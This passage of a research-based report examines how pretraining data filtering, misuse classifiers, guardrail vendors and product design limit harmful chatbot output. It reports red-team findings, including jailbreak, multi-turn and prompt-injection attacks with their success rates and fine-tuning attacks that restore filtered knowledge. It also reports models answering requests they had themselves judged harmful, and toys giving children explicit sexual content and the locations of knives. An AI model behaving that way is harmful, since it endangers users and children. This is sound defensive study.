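The model trained partly on 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained only on clean text before steering, but far less toxic after it. When 4chan made up more than 10% of the training text, the steered models became more toxic again, though they remained less toxic than the steered clean model.

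Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores ideas. A model has more features to represent than it has dimensions to put them in, so features have to share. If v is a direction of length 1 for each feature, the entanglement of feature *i* is its largest overlap with any other:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all *j* other than *i*

An entanglement of 0 means a feature has a direction to itself, and 1 means it shares its direction completely. At 0.8, pushing the model 10 units away from toxicity also moves some unrelated feature by 8 units, so the model gets worse at something else. In a toy model with 12 features in four dimensions, the most even arrangement possible still gives an entanglement of 0.43. Rare features in the toy model were the most entangled, and they became less so as the researchers added examples of them. On this account, a model that has learned from very little abuse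 has no direction for abuse that is largely separate from other features, so removing abuse also affects those features.

The table makes the 4chan model look somewhat better than it should, because strong steering did more damage to its ability to predict ordinary text. Its prediction error rose from 2.62 to 3.23, while the clean model's rose from 2.60 to 2.88. It is fairer to compare the 4chan model under weak steering with the clean model under strong steering. In that comparison, the 4chan model predicted ordinary text better and was less toxic on this benchmark (16.25 against 19.82), but it was more toxic on a second benchmark (20.09 against 13.33).

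The benefit also depended on the method of correction. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, a common way to correct a model's behavior, toxicity was 38.86 for the clean model and 27.45 for the 4chan model. After training on good examples alone, the scores were 39.27 and 37.62. Li and colleagues also attacked the steered models with 200 harmful requests, and the attack succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. With so few requests, that gap could easily be chance. These results don't justify training a commercial model on 4chan, but they are good evidence that abusive posts in pretraining don't inevitably make a model abusive.

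Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, reached a more pessimistic result with posts from X. They took four finished models with up to 8 billion parameters, continued their pretraining on posts, and then trained them again to follow instructions. They defined junk in two ways. Under the first, junk posts were short and popular, and control posts were long and had no likes, replies or reposts. For the second, they used a language model to sort posts into sensational and high-quality ones.

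Training on junk posts made the models worse at several things. Llama 3, the largest of the four, scored 57.2% on a test of science questions after training only on short, popular posts, compared with 72.1% after the control posts. It often answered without reasoning first. It also followed harmful instructions more often, as the risk scores below show (0 to 100, higher is worse).

| What Llama 3 learned from | Risk score |
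|---|---|
| No posts | 61.4 |
| Long, unpopular posts | 68.0 |
| Short, popular posts | 88.8 |
| High-quality posts | 83.8 |
| Sensational posts | 84.4 |

The last two rows show that posts the researchers' own sorting method rated as high-quality raised the risk score by 22.4 points, and sensational ones raised it by 23.0. Nearly all of the harm therefore came from continuing to train the model on posts of any kind, much as training on mathematics problems weakened the refusals of Maini's model. Length seems to have mattered more than popularity. When Xing and colleagues separated the two, short posts raised the score by 28.6 points more than long ones, while popular posts raised it by only 6.4 points more than unpopular ones.

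Retraining the model on general instructions, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk data, still left it 17.4 points riskier than the original. But these models had already been trained to refuse before they learned from X posts, whereas developers normally include social media text in pretraining and add refusal training afterwards. The experiment is therefore a good reason for caution about updating a finished model with a stream of posts, but it is weak evidence about models that learned from posts at the start.

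### Why removing toxic text can backfire

Removing toxic text from the training data lowers a model's toxic output. Longpre and colleagues filtered a collection of web pages at several levels of strictness, and the models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic writing. They were also the worst at recognising toxicity in other people's writing. The models that recognised it best were trained on data from which the researchers had removed the least toxic pages. Strict filtering, which removed 39% of the pages, also lowered question-answering scores by an average of 2.7%, though the smaller amount of text may account for part of the drop.

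A chatbot has to recognise abuse before it can decline to join in, so the two effects conflict. In 2023, Longpre and colleagues advised developers to prioritise recognition and deal with toxic output later, but they hadn't tested whether this would make a chatbot refuse more reliably.

Maini and colleagues came closer to testing it. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained models on different versions of that text. They then gave every model the same refusal training and the same mathematics problems as before.

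| Pretraining text | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| Everything | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text (score 0) | 43.8% |
| Safe text plus harmful text rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| The same plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0% |

The model trained only on the safest text did worst. The gap of five percentage points is small, and a different set of requests might have narrowed it, but there is no sign that removing the less safe text helped. Replacing it worked much better. The researchers had a language model turn a web page about postcards of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota, for example, into a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. They turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and explains why, and then into short essays on why such requests do harm.

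They got the rate down to about 8% by also inserting a warning marker into harmful passages during pretraining and steering the finished model away from text likely to contain the marker. When they introduced the marker only in fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%. So the critics are right that what a model learns early on matters, but explaining the ugly parts of the internet to the model worked after hiding them had failed.

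### Removing dangerous knowledge

Data filtering looks much better when the target is a body of facts. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their filter was a cascade much like the ones that screen chatbot traffic. They first checked documents against a list of suspicious terms, which cleared more than 90% of them, and then ran a classifier on the rest. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the list had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

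They tested the models on biology questions that experts chose as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. When the models couldn't see a list of possible answers, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Filtering didn't measurably reduce their general knowledge. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers, but the filtered models still lagged behind unfiltered ones. Safeguards added after training failed more than ten times sooner.

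This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can retrain them or run them without a safety filter. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not much in absolute terms, and that an attacker with the equipment could keep training at little extra cost. They think finding good material would be the bottleneck, since the dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

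Anthropic's own experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier built from written rules, like those in the company's safety filters, to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model kept

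(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 67%

of its advantage over guessing, and Anthropic reports the result as a 33% reduction. Tests of prose, code and general knowledge showed no significant loss. That is encouraging as far as it goes, but the unfiltered model knew so little about weapons that the experiment can't tell us much about a model that knows a lot.

Filtering out individual tokens may work better than filtering out whole documents. GPT-2 picked up some French from scraps on a few of the English pages OpenAI trained it on, and a model could learn dangerous facts the same way, from a sentence or two on an otherwise harmless page. Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore tested token filtering in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They couldn't afford to train models big enough to be dangerous, so they tried to keep small ones from learning medicine while keeping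 them good at biology.

Rathi and Radford report a slowdown of more than 7,000 times for their largest model, which has 1.8 billion parameters. The filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30 times. The filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on medical exams, and one model's output described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The effect grew with model size. If the trend holds, it would favour the developers of the biggest models, but those models are far larger than any that Rathi and Radford trained.

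After the same refusal training, models with medical tokens removed from their training data declined medical questions twice as often as unfiltered models, and they still answered other questions normally. This is surprising because models trained without toxic text are bad at recognising abuse. Models trained with whole documents removed, a cruder method, declined ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

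### Why the results seem to conflict

O'Brien and colleagues offer an explanation that fits most of this evidence. Making a nerve agent takes precise facts that appear in a small number of documents, so a developer can remove the ability by removing those documents. Being cruel takes no special facts, and a model that has learned ordinary English from novels and news has the words to compose an insult that appears nowhere in its training text.

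Rathi and Radford add another reason why refusal works for medical questions but not for abuse. To decline medical questions, their model only had to distinguish words it had learned well from words it hadn't, which is easy. To decline abuse, a model has to distinguish two uses of the same familiar words. "You people always do this" may be a grandmother complaining about her family's table manners or a racist talking to a neighbour, and a model that has seen few examples of the second has little basis for telling them apart. In a test of a related prediction, their filtered models could tell medicine from other subjects almost as well as unfiltered models could, but they struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar.

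This explanation is still a hypothesis, and all of these models are small. If it is right, the critics have chosen the wrong remedy, because data filtering works worst on the abuse they complain about and best on scientific text, which they don't object to.

### What data filtering can't reach

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about dangerous biology, and the filtered models did well on them when given a summary of the relevant paper. Adding a safeguard inside the model helped, but no combination of safeguards held up once an attacker could both supply the information and fine-tune the model. Most popular chatbots can now search the web, so they may be able to look up a missing fact. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a chatbot adds little by finding a single document that a person could find by searching, but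 a model can also assemble public information into a plan, as the chatbots did for GAO.

A capable model may also work out what its developer removed. This is unlikely for arbitrary facts, such as which mutation appeared in an experiment, and more likely for skills. A model that finds a flaw in a program by reading its code doesn't need a document that describes the flaw, and a developer could prevent this through the training text only by making the model bad at programming. Rathi and Radford's results suggest otherwise for medicine, where bigger models fell further behind, but medicine involves a lot of memorising and their models were poor reasoners. Nobody has published a comparable test on a leading model.

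Removing dangerous material from the training data also hurts honest users. The student with the dying virus cultures needs the same papers as someone with worse intentions, and a model that never learned from them can't help either person. A safety filter at least lets the company make exceptions. O'Brien and colleagues suggest recovering some of this loss by training the model without the dangerous material and letting vetted users connect it to a database that contains it. They found that filtered models can use information they are given, which is a weakness against attackers but would be useful here.

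The classifier that removes documents also makes mistakes, which are harder to notice than a blocked question. O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed a report on oil prices, a translation exercise that mentioned drought monitoring, and an encyclopedia article about a 2020 college basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short. Developers also can't easily tell in advance which classifier will work. The one that scored best in Chen and colleagues' tests, with an accuracy measure of 0.96 out of 1, took too much computing power to run on every document, so they used it to double-check documents flagged by a classifier that needed less. Filtering with the pair slightly raised the model's score on weapons questions instead of lowering it. Chen and colleagues suspect that the artificial documents in their tests were too unlike real web pages.

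Mistakes in data filtering also take longer to fix. Anthropic retrained a safety filter for Fable 5 in about two weeks. Correcting an error in the pretraining text requires repeating the most expensive stage of building a model, which an application-layer company can't do.

### Who decides what counts as toxic

Classifiers usually learn to recognize abuse from social media text. Researchers collect posts or comments, pay people to label them as offensive or harmless, and train the classifier on the labeled text. A developer who used no social media text would therefore have trouble building a filter against the abuse found there.

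The labels reflect the labellers' prejudices. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that classifiers trained on widely used collections of labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to mark a tweet as offensive if its author was African American. Many of those tweets were harmless remarks in African American English, in which some words that sound rude to outsiders are ordinary or friendly. Labellers marked fewer tweets in this dialect as offensive when the researchers told them the likely dialect, so clearer instructions remove some of the bias.

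Such a classifier does harm whether a developer uses it to filter training data or users' messages. In data filtering, it removes the writing of the people it misjudges, and the model gets worse at their language. Longpre and colleagues cite research that found little text from American minority communities left in one filtered web collection, and other research that found that GPT-3's quality filter gave higher scores to writing from wealthier postcodes. In a safety filter, the bias means that more of these people's harmless messages are blocked. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 2% of harmless messages in general and 4% of those in one dialect (both numbers are invented). Over 20 harmless messages, the chance of at least one wrongful block is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%, for most users and 1 − 0.96^20, or 56%, for speakers of the dialect.

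Filters built from written rules, like Anthropic's, don't depend on labelled tweets in the same way. But a language model writes and sorts their training examples, and that model learned from text that earlier classifiers may have filtered. A company could test its filter for dialect bias by running harmless messages in several dialects through it, then publish the false-positive rate for each.

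## Why is it harder for a company that builds on someone else's model?

A company that builds on someone else's model can't freely retrain it, look inside it or choose what it learned from, so it can't use several of the strongest defences. It can still use free filters, which now catch plainly harmful requests about as well as the leading general models do, and one toymaker seems to have repaired a product that failed badly in 2025. Skilled attackers are harder to stop, and for that the company depends mostly on its supplier.

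Application-layer companies, which make products such as tutors, companions and talking toys, build on someone else's model. Guardrail vendors are in the same position, because their filters have to fit models and products that other people designed.

### What each company has to work with

| Means | Large developer | Application-layer company | Guardrail vendor | What the gap rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
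| Model weights | Full access | None, if it rents the model | None | Retraining the model to refuse, beyond what the supplier's fine-tuning service allows |
| Activations | Full access | None, if it rents the model | None | Activation probes |
| Pretraining data | Chooses it | No say | No say | Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model |
| Attack data | Traffic from the whole service | Traffic from its own product | Traffic from many customers, if they allow it | Spotting a new jailbreak early and retraining on it |
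| Account histories | Its own users, but little about an app's users | Its own users, often in detail | Usually none | For a vendor, acting on a pattern of behaviour |
| Paid testers | Hundreds | Few or none | A specialist team | Finding rare failures before release |
| Government testing partners | British and American institutes | Rarely any | Rarely any | Expert tests of weapons safeguards |
| Delay and cost per request | Very low with a probe | Those of a second model | Low for a small filter, high for a large one | Checking everything thoroughly in a cheap or fast product |

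A company can't close the gaps in the first three rows with money alone, because large developers keep their leading models' weights secret. Without access to the model's activations, it can't use the probes that let Anthropic's newest filters run on so little compute, and has to pay for a separate model to read the text. If that model is much faster than the one it guards, it is also the kind of filter that Ball and colleagues proved must fail for some models.

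A company with less traffic has fewer chances to spot a new jailbreak. Suppose, for illustration, that one appears in every 10 million requests. A developer that handles a billion requests a day will receive it 100 times a day. An app with 100,000 requests a day will receive it about once every 100 days, and its engineers probably won't recognise it as the start of a pattern. A vendor that could pool the traffic of 500 such apps would receive it five times a day.

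The application-layer company may have better account histories than the model's developer. A tutoring company, for example, may know that a user is 12 and which class she is in, while the developer may see only an identifier.

The smaller company also inherits some of its supplier's safeguards. Anthropic doesn't offer its Constitutional Classifiers as a separate product, as Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia note in *BELLS-O* (2026), but a company that builds on Claude gets whatever filters Anthropic runs on its API. A homework tutor built on such a model therefore has less need of its own defence against questions about nerve agents, but it does need one against content that the supplier allows for adults and parents wouldn't want for their children.

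### General models against specialised filters

An application-layer company can't simply rely on buying a vendor's filter. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) found that vendors' filters were worse than what such a company could set up for itself. The "bitter lesson" is an old observation in AI research that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones.

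The researchers collected 990 prompts, a third of them harmless, a third borderline and a third harmful, and used known jailbreak techniques to make more than 5,000 disguised versions of them. They ran these through five specialised filters and six general models. The general models had no special training for the task, and the researchers told them to answer 1 if a prompt was harmful and 0 if it was not.

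| System | Type | Plain harmful requests caught | Disguised harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| NeMo (NVIDIA) | Specialised | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard (Protect AI) | Specialised | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
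| Prompt Guard (Meta) | Specialised | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

(The paper's summary table appears to have the headings of the two detection columns swapped. Its breakdown by type of harm matches the order used here.)

The score gives a quarter of the weight to each detection rate and half to avoiding false positives:

score = ¼ × plain caught + ¼ × disguised caught + ½ × (1 − harmless blocked)

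LLM Guard's score of 0.70 is much worse than it sounds, because a filter that blocks everything or nothing scores 0.5. It caught most of the disguised requests and almost none of the plain ones, which suggests that it had learned to recognise the disguise rather than the harmful content.

That comparison is a little unfair to LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, which are meant to detect jailbreaks rather than judge content. GPT-4 may also have had an advantage, because the researchers used it for the first round of labelling. But the other general models also did well, and NeMo, the best of the specialised filters, was a general model (GPT-3.5) with elaborate instructions.

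Mariaccia and colleagues also found that models often answered requests they had themselves classified as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this up to 30% of the time and Mistral Large more than half the time. An application-layer company can therefore filter harmful requests without access to the model's internals by sending each request to the model twice, once to ask whether it is harmful and once to answer it. This takes an afternoon to program and adds the price of a second call to each request.

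### A year later

*BELLS-O*, the successor to that benchmark, partly reverses the result. Waibl and colleagues, none of whom works for a vendor, tested 33 systems from 17 developers and measured delay and cost as well as accuracy.

| Test | System | Type | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | Qwen3Guard 8B | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Plain requests | gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% |
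| Disguised requests | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| Disguised requests | GPT-5.2 | General | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| Disguised requests | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 77.7% | 14.4% |

On plain requests, the best specialised filter had caught up with the best general models, and the differences among the leaders were not statistically significant. The specialised filters were also about five times as fast. However, some of them come from large developers rather than startups. Alibaba, for example, makes Qwen3Guard and lets anyone download it. That helps a toymaker that needs a filter, but makes it harder for a vendor to sell one for the same job.

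The general models still did better on disguised requests. Lakera Guard blocked 81.9% of the harmless questions that the researchers had put into jailbreak form. It would block a much smaller share of ordinary traffic, because few honest users write like that, but the result suggests that Lakera Guard, too, was reacting to form more than content. Every specialised jailbreak detector in the test blocked more than a quarter of these harmless questions. With one type of disguise, 17 of 19 systems caught less than half of the requests.

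These attacks were also chosen in advance. In the October 2025 study that Schulhoff cites, attackers adapted to each defence and defeated products from both vendors and large developers.

The specialised filters did better against prompt injection. Two of them, PIGuard and Lakera Guard, caught 92.1% and 95.6% of injected instructions, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. But Waibl and colleagues had asked the general models to look for harm, not injections, so better instructions might narrow the gap.

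Using a general model as the filter costs more and takes longer. At the prices Waibl and colleagues measured, checking a million answers with GPT-5.2 would cost $950 and add about 1.1 seconds to each. Qwen3Guard would cost $86 and add 0.13 seconds to each if it checked the answers one at a time, or cost $11 if it checked them in batches. An extra second's pause after every sentence would make a talking toy worse, so its maker might use the fast filter for everything and the slow one only for doubtful cases, as Anthropic does with its cascade.

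Buyers should be careful with published scores. In an early run of *BELLS-O*, a small Mistral model caught 97% of harmful requests, which was suspiciously better than any rival. A related Mistral model had written some of the test prompts, and the score fell to 94% after the researchers used a different model to reword them.

A filter's measured performance also depends on which prompts it is tested on. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes a filter that gave one popular set of harmful prompts an average harm score of 0.98 out of 1, so it blocked nearly all of them at almost any threshold. A subtler set averaged 0.87, and many more of those prompts got through when the researchers relaxed the threshold. A vendor that published only the first result would overstate how well its filter works.

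In *BELLS-O*, Waibl and colleagues kept only clearly harmful and clearly harmless prompts in their test of plain requests, and they tested no conversations longer than a single exchange. Public chatbots have the most trouble with dual-use requests and long conversations, so a filter that catches 94.9% in this test could do much worse in a product.

### Open models and moving ones

An application-layer company can also run an open-weight model itself. With access to the weights and activations, it can add its own refusal training and probes. But it loses the filters, account monitoring and investigators that a supplier would have provided, and it still can't change what the model learned in pretraining. The model it starts with may also be easy to attack, since Cisco found some open-weight models far more vulnerable than others. Running its own model may be a reasonable choice for a hospital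 that can't send patient records to another company. A five-person startup would probably end up with weaker protection than if it had used a supplier's hosted model.

The main attraction of an open-weight model is that it stays the same until the company changes it, while a rented model may not. Suppliers usually let customers stay on a fixed version for a while before retiring it, but they can change the filters around a model without changing the model itself. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026 with a new classifier that produced more false positives, coding products built on it inherited them.

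A newer model can also be a weaker filter. In *BELLS-O*, GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of disguised harmful requests and its successor GPT-5.4 caught 86.4%. A company that switched its filter from the old version to the new one would let through 13.6% of these requests instead of 9.5%, or 43% more, although it would also block fewer harmless requests. The researchers ran this test only once, so the exact difference is uncertain. Still, a company that builds on someone else's model should keep a few hundred test conversations and rerun them regularly, even if the supplier hasn't announced a change.

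### The customer's own rules

Vendors reply that comparisons like these miss much of what their customers pay for. A general filter looks for bombs and abuse, but a bank may also need to stop its chatbot from giving investment advice, and an airline doesn't want its chatbot to recommend a rival. The vendor Guardrails AI includes topic restrictions and mentions of competitors in its own index of 24 systems. (Its products lead most of the index's categories, as Waibl and colleagues point out.)

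The vendors are right that one set of rules doesn't suit everyone. Before testing its filter on public benchmarks, *Iris Content Guard* (2026) used two language models to compare each item's label with the company's policy. Both models disagreed with the label for 16% of the requests, and in most of those cases the benchmark labeled a request harmful when the policy allowed it. A filter that followed this policy perfectly would therefore appear to get about 16% of the requests wrong.

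The 2025 benchmark offers weak evidence of the same thing. The general models had one clear weak spot, "expert advice", where GPT-4 flagged 9 of 30 prompts and DeepSeek V3 flagged only one. Lakera Guard flagged 13, and Meta's Llama Guard 4, a specialised filter that the researchers included in this part of the test, flagged 14. The general models may have classed giving advice as acceptable. A company that answers to a regulator might disagree, but it would also find 14 out of 30 too low.

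However, the argument also counts against vendors' standard filters, which may fit a customer's product no better than a general model does. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) found that an earlier version of Llama Guard caught 85% of violations in a set that the researchers had put together themselves but only 54% of prompt injections aimed at AI agents, with about the same rate of false alarms. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) put filters around AI agents that carry out physical tasks. Llama Guard raised false alarms on 2.68% of harmless tasks when it checked the agent's input and on 18.39% when it checked the agent's detailed plan, perhaps because a plan full of verbs like "cut" looks dangerous out of context.

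A customer with unusual rules doesn't necessarily need a vendor either. The general models in the 2025 benchmark had no policy to follow, only the words "harmful" and "benign". A bank could paste its own policy into a general model's instructions, and OpenAI gives away a model, gpt-oss-safeguard, for this purpose. A fair test would give the bank's rules to both a vendor and a general model and compare the results. Neither of the two BELLS benchmarks did this.

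A good vendor's main advantage may be that it keeps its filter up to date. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a small filter that the Chinese security company Sangfor deployed in March 2026. Sangfor's security staff had written most of the roughly 200,000 training examples to clients' requirements. Between April and June, the company monitored live traffic for threats the filter had missed, selected three new jailbreak techniques and three new kinds of content, including help with gambling, and trained six more versions. An app developer busy with a launch is unlikely to do this, even if the filter is free.

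### What the buyers bought

Larger security firms have bought several vendors. Cisco acquired Robust Intelligence in 2024, and in 2025 Palo Alto Networks acquired Protect AI and Check Point acquired Lakera. These purchases are good evidence that the buyers expected companies to spend money on AI security, but little evidence that the filters work. A security firm might want a vendor's staff, its customers or something to add to an existing contract, and Protect AI also sold products other than filters.

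Mariaccia and colleagues ran their tests in January and February 2025. Protect AI's free filter caught almost no plain harmful requests, and Lakera's wrongly blocked one harmless request in ten. Both companies were still sold later that year. The new owners could improve the filters, since they have more customers to learn from and more money for testers, and a test written by someone else would show whether they had.

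### Talking toys

AI toys show what happens when neither the supplier nor the product company takes full responsibility. In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund published *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, for which Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested toys with chatbots inside. They bought four, but one couldn't stay connected to the internet. The others were Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy; Grok, a plush rocket from Curio that is unrelated to xAI's chatbot; and the robot Miko 3. Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless its owner chose another model. Curio listed OpenAI among the companies that might receive a child's data, and Miko didn't make clear which model its robot used.

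The researchers asked the toys where to find dangerous things around the house. Curio's rocket refused most of these questions but suggested looking for plastic bags in a kitchen drawer. Miko 3, set for a five-year-old, gave locations for plastic bags and matches. Kumma gave locations for those and for knives and pills, sometimes while advising the child to ask an adult. When it ran a Mistral model instead of OpenAI's, Kumma also explained step by step how to light a match.

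All three toys mostly avoided sex, drugs and violence when these came up early in a conversation. The researchers then kept talking for ten minutes to an hour. Curio's rocket continued to refuse. Miko 3 usually treated each prompt as a new conversation, which made conversations dull but left little room for its safeguards to weaken. Kumma discussed sex in explicit detail and introduced sexual topics that the researchers hadn't mentioned.

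Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a child probably wouldn't ask these questions in the same way, and they present the answers as a sample, not a failure rate. Still, the toymaker's own choices evidently matter a great deal, because one toy failed much worse than the others even though all three used commercial language models and at least two seem to have relied partly on OpenAI's.

OpenAI doesn't let children under 13 use ChatGPT, but it allows other companies to put its models into toys for them. It told the researchers that its policies require those companies to "keep minors safe", that it offers them tools to detect harmful content and that it monitors for violations. The researchers couldn't tell whether toymakers had to use the tools. This arrangement splits up the information a filter needs. OpenAI has the better classifiers, but its traffic doesn't show whether an answer about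 sex that would be acceptable for an adult is going to a five-year-old. The toymaker knows who the listener is but may have no effective filter.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days of the report, telling OPB that it did so "for violating our policies" (*Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn*, 2025). PIRG researchers then signed up as developers with five companies to see how hard it would be for a toymaker to get access, according to Landymore in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. Only Anthropic asked what they planned to build and whether it was for minors. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. On three of the platforms, the researchers built a chatbot that imitated a teddy bear, each time in under 15 minutes.

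FoloToy was still advertising access to OpenAI's GPT-5.1, although OpenAI said the suspension remained in force. PIRG couldn't establish whether the toymaker was making a false claim or had opened another account. Google bans its models from products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use Google's models. Suppliers could easily fix part of this problem by asking every developer whether children will use the product and switching on a stricter filter if so. Some developers would lie, but the supplier would then at least have a clear reason to ban them.

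PIRG tested seven toys the next year, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Alilo's plastic bunny, sold for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, although the company had promised a "rigorous and detailed review" in December 2025. A panda from GoLabs listed ten places to look for knives. The bunny's and panda's filters became less reliable as the conversations went on.

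FoloToy and Alilo had about a year to fix the same kind of problem, and apparently only FoloToy did. Its repaired bear is hard to reconcile with the claim that a company can't fix what its supplier hasn't, though it doesn't prove that every small company could do the same, and PIRG's testers aren't determined attackers. Miko also seems to have improved. It had failed badly when Common Sense Media asked about places to jump from, but the company says PIRG named its guardrails the most consistent in its 2026 report.

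NBC News also found that month that a plush cat from Contixo, advertised for "safe roleplay" from the age of three, described massacres and sexual violence in real historical atrocities (Tangermann, 2026, *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*). Much of this could come from an encyclopedia, so a filter designed for adults would probably not block it. Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to stop selling the cat online.

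California lawmakers went further in September 2026, passing a four-year ban on making and selling certain companion chatbot toys for children under 16, starting on January 1, 2027. New York followed on November 24 with a five-year ban covering children aged 12 and under, starting on February 22, according to *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026).

Amazon now requires approval before a brand can sell AI toys on its site, and it has removed many that were already listed. The campaign group Fairplay says these include toys from Miko, Curio, Alilo and GoLabs, so Amazon removed toys from companies that did fairly well in PIRG's tests as well as from those that did badly. Fairplay also says it is unclear how Amazon will decide which brands to approve. A sensible first step would be to talk with each toy for an hour, with the toy set to the youngest age on its box.

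## Can careful product design make up for an imperfect filter?

Careful product design can often make up for an imperfect filter if the product has a narrow purpose. A company that shows users only reviewed answers, or prevents text from strangers from influencing an assistant's decisions, can rule out failures that a filter can only make less common. However, the product then answers fewer questions and finishes fewer tasks. The design also protects only that product's users, since an attacker can switch to a less carefully designed product.

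### The case for looking beyond the model

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people use it. Their main example is a phishing email, in which a criminal may write only that a project is due and ask the reader to click a link. The harm is in the malicious web page behind the link, which is not part of what the model is given. A model that refused to write such emails would have to refuse ordinary office emails too.

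They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, where the attack arrives. Email scanners and lists of malicious addresses stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote it. They also think misuse is much easier to catch afterwards, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account instead of judging each one alone.

The two accept that the argument has exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. They also think a model can reasonably refuse to make any nude images, even though some requests are innocent, because society would lose much less from that than from a model refusing to write emails.

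Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product, and that blanket statements excluding either don't help. This is hard to dispute, and the exceptions already amount to a partial concession.

A stronger objection is that one developer's improvement reaches every product built on its model. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) tested three developers' APIs with the same kinds of multi-turn attack. The attacks got fully harmful answers in 62% of runs against Google's Gemini and 2% against Anthropic's Claude Haiku. Every company that builds on the weaker model has to make up that difference itself, and many won't.

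Biology is another difficulty. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the only way to guarantee that a model never helps a bioterrorist is to have it refuse all help with bioengineering. They meant this as a reason not to seek such a guarantee. Two years later Anthropic came close to imposing that blanket refusal on Fable 5. Narayanan and Kapoor had described the trade-off correctly, but with a more capable model, the risk of helping a bioterrorist looked worse than the loss of help for legitimate work.

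Some risks also arise before anyone has designed a product. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, use "downstream" for safety in a particular setting, such as a self-driving car on a certain kind of road, and "upstream" for the safety of the general model, including whether it could evade human control. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, complains that many proposals for regulating AI ignore the difficulty of creating powerful systems safely. A toymaker can do nothing about that difficulty. Application-layer companies control little besides downstream safety, so the argument for careful product design is most useful to them.

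### What a small company can restrict

*AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives an extreme example, an app that takes a photo and can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". The user sees one of those two labels, however clever or malicious the model is. Most products need a wider range of outputs, but their makers can restrict it in similar ways.

| Design | What it prevents | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
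| Closed list of topics or requests | Most answers outside the product's purpose | Reasonable requests that nobody thought to list |
| Answers chosen from approved text | Any wording that a person hasn't checked | Answers fitted to the user's own case |
| Small model trained on curated material | Detailed answers on subjects it never learned | Breadth, and often accuracy |
| No open conversation for young children | Long conversations that drift somewhere bad | The free talk that sells many of these products |
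| Age and identity checks | Answers meant for adults reaching children | Privacy, and users who can't prove their age |
| Human review | Serious mistakes that a person can recognise | Speed and money |
| Limits per account | Long series of attempts and very long conversations | Heavy but legitimate use |

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, work through several of these designs. For a furniture shop's chatbot, they suggest a list of approved requests. The software turns the customer's message and each approved request into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, **a** and **b**, and measures how closely the two point in the same direction:

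similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

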